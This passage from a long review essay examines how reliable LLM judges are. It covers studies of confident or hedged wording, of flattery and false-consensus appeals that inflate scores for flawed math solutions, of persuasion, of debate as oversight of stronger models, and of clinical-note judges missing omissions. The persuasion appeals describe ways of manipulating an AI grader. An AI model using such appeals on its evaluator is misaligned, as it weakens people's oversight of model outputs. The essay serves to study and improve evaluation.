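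Tapwal and colleagues report that even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical, 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. That would make two explanations for the same verdict on the same texts at least as close to opposite as to unrelated, which is hard to believe. They also give no confidence intervals.

Passing the label tests also doesn't show that a judge is reasoning rather than rationalising. A judge could ignore every label, prefer the smoother summary at first sight, then find reasons for that preference, and still pass. Tapwal and colleagues accept this, calling stability under irrelevant cues necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. They didn't use reasoning models as judges or vary how long the judges thought.

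A more direct test would be to interrupt a reasoning judge at several points and ask for its verdict each time. Some of the answers being judged would contain a flaw that takes a while to find. If the judge found the flaw but kept its early verdict, that would be good evidence that its later reasoning was justifying a verdict already reached.

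## Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stating a wrong answer confidently makes it more convincing to LLM judges. It used five judges, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, none of them reasoning models. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing the facts. In one of the two tests, the judge decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

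Most judges preferred neutral wording to emphatic wording, and emphatic wording to hedging. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reacted strongly to both when it judged answers written by GPT-4:

| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95.0% | 53.2% |
| Emphatic | 90.1% | 38.4% |
| Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% |

Emphasis therefore made wrong answers less likely to be accepted. Hedging did much more harm, because about half of the right answers were no longer accepted once they were hedged. The 70-billion-parameter model was affected far less and still accepted 91.8% of the hedged right answers. Human judges assessed the content and ignored the phrases.

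The penalty for hedging matters because it puts models that express doubt at a disadvantage. When Lee and colleagues added hedges to a stronger model's answers, more than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to a weaker model's answers.

Tapwal and colleagues later found that confident wording had the opposite effect, with judges shifting towards the more confident of two equally good summaries. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task or on how a text expresses its confidence.

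### Flattery, pity and other appeals

Some of the same researchers then tried addressing the judge directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and asked 14 judges to score them from 0 to 5. They then added seven kinds of remark that had nothing to do with the mathematics. Two falsely claimed that a majority or an expert endorsed the solution. The others flattered the judge, asked for pity, mentioned the writer's effort, suggested that a judge who values logic would naturally agree, or said that the judge had approved similar work before.

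The appeal to past approval, which the researchers call consistency, worked best. Among the four judges they report in most detail, it raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The average rise in those 22 was 3.55%, or 3.2% with the other two combinations included. The largest rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19.

These effects are small. A 3.2% rise adds about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the same four judges had already given the flawed solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 without any persuasive language. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but giving wrong solutions an average of 4.4 out of 5 is a more serious problem than being swayed slightly by flattery.

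Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but they count any rise in scores on any benchmark as a successful attack. The scores GPT-4o gave fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, and the average change across all 42 was a 0.7% drop. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, which resembles the backlash against fake citations.

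The main test also contained no sound solutions, so it can't show whether the appeals made judges worse at telling sound solutions from flawed ones or just more generous to both. A smaller pairwise test suggests that the appeals mainly turned ties into wins for the solutions that carried them. Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems. Adding the consistency appeal to one solution in each pair raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. Ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other solution's share of wins hardly changed, from 41% to 40.5%.

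None of the 14 judges was a reasoning model, but the researchers asked one, Qwen 2.5 14B, to reason step by step before giving a score. This tended to increase the effect of the appeals, and they report that the persuasive language often appeared in the judge's justification. A direct instruction to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals, including consistency and pity, but not others.

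The step-by-step result is this study's clearest sign that reasoning can make a judge more susceptible to persuasion, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one judge on one benchmark, where the seven appeals had originally raised scores by 0.1% to 1.8%.

### Sticking to a right answer

Unlike an appeal to pity, an argument for a wrong answer makes claims that a judge can check and may know to be false. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether thinking helps models resist such arguments. The models in this study answered questions instead of grading answers, but like a judge, they had to decide whether to accept someone else's argument.

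The researchers first gave each model four-option exam questions and kept those it answered correctly. Another model then argued for a wrong option, under instructions to assume that the option was true and persuade others of it. The first model read the argument and answered again. The persuasion rate is

questions on which the model adopts the wrong option / questions it first answered correctly

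Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, can run with thinking on or off. When they saw only the persuader's finished argument, turning thinking on reduced how often they were persuaded by an average of 3.4 percentage points. In another condition, they also saw the thinking of persuaders that were reasoning models, and turning on their own thinking reduced the rate by 10.4 points.

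Thinking therefore protected these models most when the opposing argument was longest. But including the persuader's thinking raised persuasion rates by about 21 points on average. The two averages cover different sets of models, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a writer may gain more from showing its reasoning than a reader gains from thinking.

In ordinary models, the prompt "Let's think step by step" also lowered persuasion rates, but only slightly. The opposite happened to Qwen 2.5 14B when it graded mathematics. A likely reason is that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had just answered correctly, so thinking could bring back the right answer. A judge grading a flawed solution may never have found the flaw.

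A model that can give the right answer can still reason to a wrong one. One question was which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics, and the persuader argued for humans because a virus has to adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. In its thinking, the persuaded model considered this argument, decided that the question was about where the virus adapted, not where it originated, and chose humans. Like R1 in the Corelli example, it reinterpreted the question to fit the suggested answer.

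Much of a long argument's power had nothing to do with its content, at least against a weak reader. The researchers had Hunyuan-7B write arguments for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, and replaced the thinking in them with other text of the same length:

| What accompanied the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
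| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding worked nearly as well as reasoning. Repeating the conclusion did better, although stating it once among padding worked just as well, at about 73%. Content still mattered, since mismatched reasoning made the argument less convincing than no reasoning at all (bottom row). The researchers didn't test these substitutions on a model using extended thinking, which would show whether thinking helps a judge discount length.

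A judge also needs to accept good arguments, and a low persuasion rate doesn't show that it can. Every argument in the exam-question test was for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would have a perfect score. To reduce persuasion, the researchers tried a prompt telling the model to look for unsupported and purely rhetorical claims. It worked, but they warn that it can also stop a model from changing its mind when it should.

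### Arguments that may be right

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight ordinary models with arguments for both right and wrong answers. They collected multiple-choice questions on which a model and a challenger disagreed, with the model right about half the time and the challenger right the rest. They then showed the model the challenger's answer as a reply from the user, with all, half or none of the challenger's reasoning.

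They also tried a side-by-side comparison, where the model saw its own answer and the challenger's together and chose which was more accurate. The last column below is a rough estimate, based on the two switching rates, of how often models would end up right if half of their first answers were right.

| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer for the right one | Right at the end |
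|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 58% |
| Reply with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 59% |
| Reply with all the reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 61% |
| Bare assertion ("The answer should be ...") | 75.7% | 92.9% | 59% |
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 62% |

More detailed reasoning persuaded the models whether or not it was correct. It nearly tripled the share of right answers they gave up, but it also doubled the share of wrong answers they corrected, and final accuracy rose by about three points. A bare assertion, with no reasons given, was the most persuasive of the six challenges the researchers tried, but the models ended up about as accurate after it as after the others.

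The side-by-side verdict did best, and Kim and Khashabi recommend it for correcting models. But its advantage over a reply with full reasoning is less than two points of accuracy, and nearly all of it comes from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which deferred heavily to users but were much more discerning when they compared the answers directly. For the other six models, the average difference between the rates in the two middle columns was 22.6 points after a reply and 22.5 side by side. Only GPT-4o mini changed its answer more often side by side than in reply to a challenge.

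In practice, a candidate should not be allowed to argue with a judge after the verdict. None of the eight models was a reasoning model, so the study can't show whether thinking would make a larger share of the switches correct or just reduce their number.

### Answers that show their working

A judge may see a reasoning model's thinking along with its answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how seeing the thinking affects the verdict. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got only 23.2% right. Ten judges then marked whether they were "certain" (a pass) or "uncertain" that each answer was correct, both with and without seeing the reasoning.

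Qwen3-8B, judging its own model's answers, passed 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Stronger judges mostly went the other way, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropping from 43.0% to 18.8%. The reported figures also show which answers each judge passed, and how accurate it would be if half of the answers were right:

| Judge | Right answers passed, reasoning hidden → shown | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy if half were right |
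|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 67% → 55% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 81% → 74% |

Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective and say that they sometimes use the reasoning to judge better. Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, because that share of the answers was wrong. Claude mostly became stricter, and its agreement would have fallen on an even mix of right and wrong answers. Of the four judges in the table, only DeepSeek-V3.1 would have improved on such a mix, and only slightly.

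A model's reasoning can help judges spot a wrong answer or persuade them to accept it. Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources date the first import to 1957. The reference answer was 1957, and the strong judges spotted the mistake. In another case, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman as the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. Its reasoning began by placing the song on the wrong album, but the rest was coherent enough to convince the weak judges.

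The strong judges lost their resistance when a stronger model wrote the answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the questions correctly, and every judge tested passed more of its answers when shown its reasoning. GPT-4o passed 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it, while Claude's share rose from 12% to 63%. Strong judges' resistance thus seems to depend on how good the writer is, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to supervise a more capable one.

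Judges were harder to mislead on mathematics. In a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, GPT-4o accepted one wrong answer as correct without the reasoning and six with it. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 without the reasoning and 59 with it.

The judges also reacted to how well the reasoning read. The researchers added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning, including one giving the number of bones in an adult skeleton. GPT-4o's pass rate on this set of questions fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. Putting the same statements at the end of the reasoning lowered it only to 39.2%. Making the statements false usually reduced pass rates further, but pass rates didn't consistently fall as the number of false statements rose.

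All the judges gave their verdicts without thinking first, including Qwen3-8B, which can think. A judge that worked out its own answer could at least compare it with the reasoning it was shown, as the Qwen3 judge did when it counted the sevens in 50!. Zhao, Li and colleagues found larger protection when persuaders showed their thinking, which also suggests that thinking before judging would help. On obscure facts, a thinking judge might have no answer of its own to compare.

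### One advocate or two

Unlike the judges discussed so far, those in Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, mostly couldn't have known the answers, because the questions were about science-fiction stories that only the advocates had read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one.

In consultancy, a single advocate argues for an assigned answer over three rounds, and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers. The advocates can quote from the story, and software marks each quotation that matches the text, so the judge knows those quotations are accurate but not whether they are a fair selection. A lone consultant is therefore much like Milgrom's salesman, except that the consultant can also surround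 true passages with false claims.

| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The consultancy result for AI judges is worse than it may look. If a judge sides with advocates for right answers at a rate h and with advocates for wrong answers at a rate d, its accuracy is

½ + (h − d)/2

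An accuracy of 54% means that h and d differ by only 8 percentage points, so the AI judges were almost as likely to believe an advocate for the wrong answer as one for the right answer. For the people, the difference was 56 points.

Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This lowered the judge's accuracy with consultants, because it helped them most when they argued for wrong answers, but raised it with debaters, because those arguing for the right answer gained more than their opponents. The result supports debate as a way to supervise capable models, but it may depend on the verified quotations. An AI judge did worse when the advocates could only argue, and better when they could only quote.

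In consultancy, human judges most often erred by failing to draw out key passages that an advocate for the wrong answer had held back. In a debate, the opposing advocate has a reason to quote those passages, and judges usually erred because the advocate for the right answer had chosen weak quotations. A sceptical judge in consultancy can suspect that something is missing, but cannot read the story and so has to ask the right question to find out what.

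Taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by 4 points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Repeating the verdict doesn't give the judge access to passages that nobody quoted. None of the judges in this experiment, which also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral, were reasoning models. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict the right verdict on human debates made it a better judge, while training it to imitate people's written reasoning made it a worse one.

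### Debates about facts the judge may know

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Judges chose a statement before and after each debate. The researchers selected human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

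Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those in the consultancy group. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but its accuracy started below chance and ended not far above it. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, too few to establish that the debate group ended more accurate than the consultancy group.

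The AI judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Two other small open models also lost accuracy. Consultancy, however, significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Claude still finished both exercises well ahead of the people because it already knew most of the answers. The contrast in the paper's title therefore refers to who improved rather than who was more accurate.

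Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, as the quotations did in the 2024 experiment. A judge that already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and can still be misled by it. To give the AI judges something to correct, the researchers also told them in the prompt to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Debate raised Claude's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was told to hold the true belief, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was told to hold the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These models may have been following the instruction to hold the belief, so the results are weak evidence of how hard their real beliefs are to change.

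Judges can also talk one another out of a right answer. When three copies of Claude discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong one switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Requiring the three to agree lowered their accuracy further. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, a judge that was alone in its answer was instead more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

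Several judges in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can think at length before answering. The main comparison doesn't separate verdicts given with thinking from those given without it, so it doesn't show whether thinking contributed to GPT-5.2's gain or Claude's loss. Running the same debates and consultancies with one judge's thinking switched on and off would settle this. The consultancies would be the harder test, because they have no opposing advocate to point out what the first one left out.

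## Incomplete answers: clinical notes with one fact removed

In Khan and colleagues' experiments with a single consultant, the judges could not read the story, so they had no direct way to find a passage the consultant had held back. A judge of clinical notes can read a transcript of the patient's whole consultation. If a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, the allergy is still in the transcript.

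Omissions are a common fault in notes drafted by software that listens to consultations. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences from one such system. They found an omission rate of 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content. Omissions are also harder to catch than invented sentences, because a doctor has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing.

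Fox and colleagues tested whether model judges catch these omissions, and whether the same judges do better with extended thinking. Their experiment is the most direct test of the second question so far.

### Building notes with a known gap

The experiment needed notes known to lack a particular fact. Two public datasets pair transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but those notes were unreliable references. When a model compared 98 of them with their transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one dataset and 7.1 in the other.

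Fox and colleagues therefore started from the transcripts, which come from acted or invented consultations. A model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Three more model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia and information from outside the transcript. Another model then used the list to repair the clinician's note, and the repaired note became the sound version. To check the listing step, the researchers ran it on 27 consultations for which people had already written fact lists, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on those lists.

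Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted 71 of 126 attempts. The panel rejected the rest mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The main tests use 495 pairs of notes. In 202 pairs, the flawed note contains an added or altered statement. In the other 293, the flawed note omits one fact. That fact is absent from the whole note in 150 of these pairs, partly present in 86, and fully restated elsewhere in the note in 57. For example, a note might leave a finding out of the examination section but still cite it in the doctor's assessment.

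Two models also graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. A written rubric raised agreement between models on these grades from 0.18 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What judges miss without thinking

The first tests used one GPT-family model with thinking off. The researchers varied whether the judge checked only that the note was faithful to the transcript or also that it was complete, whether it gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged once or combined eight attempts. Across the eight resulting designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

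The low end of the omission range is a little unfair, because four of the designs never asked about completeness and a note with a missing fact can still be faithful. But the four that did ask scored only 0.54 to 0.63. The best of them scored 0.69 when the fact was missing entirely, 0.61 when part of it remained, and 0.53 when the note restated it elsewhere.

Asking about completeness mainly made the judges stricter. For the judge that gave a single yes/no verdict, it raised detection of omissions from 9.6% to 40.3% and false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. It had the same effect in Fox and colleagues' threshold test on physician-labelled texts from *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark that contains false statements but no omissions.

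Errors of commission, which MEDEC tests, were much easier to catch than omissions. With its threshold set to produce 10% false alarms, the best of the eight designs caught 51.3% of the MEDEC errors, even though it had no transcript to check them against. On the omission test, where it had the transcript, it caught 8.3% of flawed notes and flagged 6.5% of sound ones.

A similar weakness appears outside medicine. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four judges worked mathematics solutions with either a step deleted or a fact invented. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones. The three smaller judges were about equally bad at detecting either flaw. The judges may sometimes have been right to pass a solution with a deleted step, because the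 prompt asked only whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer the missing step.

### The same prompts with room to think

Fox and colleagues then turned thinking on and tested 151 pairs not used in any earlier tuning, 131 with omissions and 20 with commissions. They kept the prompts identical and changed only the effort setting and the output limit, which they raised from 1,024 to 12,000 tokens.

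The researchers compared four prompts. The first was a plain request for a score on faithfulness and completeness. The second added a list of the transcript's facts. The third was the best prompt the researchers could write by hand, with eight worked examples. The fourth came from an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt using feedback on the judge's mistakes. The resulting prompt had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

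| Prompt | Omissions, no thinking | Omissions, high effort | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| Plain, with a list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Hand-engineered | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
| Optimised | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

The plain prompt scored 0.641 at medium effort, between its other two scores. Its gain at high effort is equivalent to ordering 13 more of the 131 omission pairs correctly. So thinking helps a judge find omissions when the material it is given contains the missing facts.

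Thinking also narrowed the range of scores across the four prompts, from 0.55–0.64 without it to 0.65–0.70 with it. Thinking apparently provided much of the same benefit as a better prompt, which would explain why the hand-engineered prompt gained so little from thinking. However, several of these scores come from a single run, and the plain prompt's score without thinking varied from 0.508 to 0.603 over three runs.

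Thinking helped least with facts that the note restated elsewhere. On those pairs, all four prompts stayed at chance, between 0.495 and 0.546.

The judges also got better at commissions, and Fox and colleagues conclude that thinking widens the gap between commissions and omissions. They based this on only 20 commission pairs, and their larger test doesn't support it. On the full set, which has 202 commission pairs, thinking raised the optimised prompt's score from 0.861 to 0.978 on commissions and from 0.549 to 0.670 on omissions, so the gap stayed at 0.31.

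In another setting, too, thinking seems to help models notice missing evidence, but not reliably. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text, and withheld one or the other. Thinking made the models more likely to say they had too little evidence, and these warnings were about as accurate as those given without thinking. But on a task about films, models with thinking on called only 24.1% of inputs insufficient, even though restoring the missing evidence changed 78.4% of their answers.

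### Why a gap is hard to find

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested a much simpler version of the problem. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. A short computer program could do this perfectly. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off scored 73.5 out of 100, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2. The score is F1, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or names one that isn't missing. When the task was to find stray lines added to the poems instead, all three models scored about 99.5.

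Their explanation is based on attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words to draw on while it processes the current one. Attention can pick out an added line by matching its words, but a missing line leaves no words in the copy to match.

To test this, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude's average score across poems, number sequences and code rose from 66.9 to 83.3. Turning on thinking instead of adding these markers raised it only to 69.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from thinking, from 63.6 to 71.2. Thinking used about 8,000 extra tokens on average, roughly three times the length of the original document. The researchers suspect that some models were writing the document out again to compare the two versions.

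The marker experiment is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader. And a judge of clinical notes can attend to the missing fact, whose words are in the transcript. The judge may miss the fact because it goes through the note and checks each statement against the transcript. That would catch every false statement but not the missing allergy. To find the allergy, the judge has to go through the transcript and check each fact against the note.

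Some evidence suggests that people don't share this blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed messages to patients drafted by a model. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors. Their task was different, so the comparison with model judges is only rough.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

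The remedy is to make the judge work from the transcript. In Fox and colleagues' basic version, a model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then says whether the note contains each one. This replaces an open question ("is anything missing?") with a series of closed ones ("does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"). Like PlanJudge, the method sets what to check before the judge reads the text it is evaluating.

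With no thinking, this judge scored 0.786 on the held-out omissions, 0.216 higher than the plain judge's 0.570. Giving the plain judge a list of facts, while still asking for one overall score, raised its score by 0.064, about 30% of that difference. Giving it thinking raised its score by 0.100, or 46% of the difference.

The effects of the list and the thinking overlap. If they were independent, a judge with both should have scored about 0.734, but it scored 0.699, probably because a judge that can think already lists some of the facts itself. The remaining gain of 0.087 appeared only when the judge had to give a separate verdict on each fact. Extra computation doesn't easily explain this gain, because the judge with the list and thinking cost about three times as much per note as checking the facts separately. The two lists differed slightly, so the split is approximate.

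A single overall score seems to lose much of what the judge could find. Even with the list in its prompt, the judge without extended thinking used only four different scores across all 198 notes. If two notes each get an 8, the score can't show that one of them omits an allergy.

Results from two other judges support this account. One split its evaluation into general criteria, with an open question for each, and scored only 0.568 on omissions in the full set. Another generated a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript and scored 0.647. Breaking the task into parts evidently helps only when the parts are specific enough to check.

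However, a judge that checks only for expected facts is not designed to catch invented ones, and the fact-by-fact judge scored 0.650 on commissions. A hospital using this method would need a second judge to check that the statements in the note are true.

### Catching omissions one note at a time

The judge has to turn its verdicts on individual facts into a decision about the whole note. Flagging every note that lacks any fact doesn't work, because no real note records everything. Fox and colleagues built a simple judge that checked about 62 facts per consultation, and under that kind of rule it flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. Averaging the verdicts doesn't work well either, since one missing fact in about 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points.

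Grading the facts first and flagging a note only if a critical fact was absent worked better than averaging the same verdicts. On the held-out notes, this rule detected 20.6% of omissions, compared with 7.6% for averaging, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

The optimised prompt offers a simpler alternative. When allowed to think, it gave nearly all the sound notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. The table compares the two methods on the full set, using a majority of three runs for the optimised prompt:

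| | Fact-by-fact check with the critical-fact rule | Optimised prompt with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Omissions detected when the fact is restated elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

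Thinking made the biggest practical difference here. Without it, the optimised prompt detected at most 7.7% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. The prompt required many steps, and the judge could carry them out only when it had room to write them down. With thinking on, the plain prompt matched the optimised one on paired discrimination. This much simpler prompt might therefore work as well, but nobody tested whether a judge using it would also give sound notes a 10.

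Suppose 150 of every 1,000 notes have an omission, which is close to the rate the researchers verified in notes from commercial products (87 in 565). The critical-fact rule would correctly flag 37 of those 150 notes and wrongly flag 23 others. The optimised prompt would correctly flag 55 and wrongly flag 53, so both would miss most of the omissions.

Real notes were harder to judge. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 commercial notes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified problem. The optimised prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the others. The critical-fact rule flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review had missed.

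After the researchers reset its threshold, the optimised prompt detected 32.2% of the verified omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The best of the original eight designs detected 29.9% with 9.8% false alarms. Thinking and a good procedure therefore still helped on real notes, but much less than on the constructed ones.

Neither method can do much when the removed fact is restated elsewhere in the note, and perhaps neither should. The researchers built 61 pairs of this kind. In 37 of them, the surviving mention was in the assessment and plan, where a doctor reading the whole note would find it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the missing statement, so a doctor who read only the allergy section, for instance, could miss it.

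The fact-by-fact check may also require less computation in future. *OmitEHR* (2026) learns which facts matter from clinicians' past summaries, then has a judge check only the highest-ranked sentences of the patient's record, so the number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the record.

### Reasons for doubt

To build the test, the researchers first had a model list the facts in a transcript. The fact-by-fact method starts with the same step and uses the same model. It might therefore do well because it makes the same choices as the test about what counts as a fact.

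Fox and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. Their simple 62-fact judge used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and it scored 0.801 on the same omissions, so the result doesn't depend on one model recognising its own list. But every omission in the test is a discrete fact that can be listed. A note can also mislead by losing the order of events or the emphasis a patient gave to a symptom, and a list might not capture that.

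The commercial notes provide a partial check, since nobody planted their omissions. The critical-fact rule flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them the fact flagged as missing was the one the earlier review had found missing. The figure of 34 is approximate because a word-matching program made the comparison.

Circularity is less of a problem for the results on extended thinking. The plain judge got the same notes and prompt with and without extended thinking, so any bias in how the researchers built the notes should have affected both scores.

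A more serious limitation is that those results come mainly from one GPT-family model. The researchers repeated some tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found the same weakness, with the plain prompt scoring 0.961 on commissions and 0.683 on omissions. But Gemini can't run with thinking fully off, so they couldn't measure how much thinking added. The optimised prompt did work with Gemini at high effort, detecting 34.4% of omissions with 6.4% false alarms.

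Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the fact-by-fact method themselves. A doctor who is one of the paper's authors compared it with an ordinary judge on ten notes where the two disagreed. He or she didn't know which method had given which verdict, and sided with the fact-by-fact method every time. An independent clinician checked only the severity rubric. In the researchers' favour, they published the prompts and test results, including a score of 0.518 on omissions for a judge from their own product. The results also show that their cheaper optimised prompt detected more omissions than the fact-by-fact method.

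### When the judge has no transcript

All of these judges had the full source, which makes the task much easier than judging most answers. If a patient asks a chatbot whether a medicine is safe, the judge has no transcript to check the reply against and must already know what it should mention.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tested whether three models could detect incomplete chatbot answers to medical questions. On answers that clinicians had checked for omissions, the models' area under the curve was between 0.49 and 0.56, or roughly chance. On a second dataset, which GPT-4.1 had assessed using criteria written by clinicians, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

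GPT-5 Mini, the only reasoning model of the three, scored highest, at 0.66, but Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.65. The researchers also tried a longer prompt with worked examples, an instruction to look for missing information, and a four-step reasoning procedure. They report that this only made the judges stricter. That is nearly right, since the area under the curve rose by an average of less than 0.02 across 12 comparisons. But on one test, Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Explicit steps may help an ordinary model more than one that already reasons.

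Asking narrower questions has had mixed results here too. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), Hussain, Malin and colleagues had a model rate mental-health chatbot answers on features such as factual accuracy and professional tone, then trained a conventional classifier on the ratings. Its F1 score for omissions was 0.64 on the researchers' own dataset, where under 4% of answers had one. On a public dataset it was about 0.59, lower than the 0.68 that flagging every answer would have scored, because 511 of the 994 answers had omissions. None of the features compared the answer with a list of what it should contain.

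Without a source, the judge would have to produce such a list from memory, and models are worse at that than at checking individual items. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared the two abilities on a task where all the correct answers were known. Scores for judging whether an item belonged rose from 0.60 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 0.77 for the largest, while scores for listing the items rose from 0.26 to 0.48. A judge that could confirm that an answer should mention a drug interaction may still leave it off its own list.

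A judge of selected evidence usually faces the same difficulty whether the evidence supports a medical claim or a news story. The clinical tests also lack the clue a sceptical judge would rely on, because the researchers removed facts without trying to favour any conclusion.

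## Selected evidence: mixed fact-check records and misleading news previews

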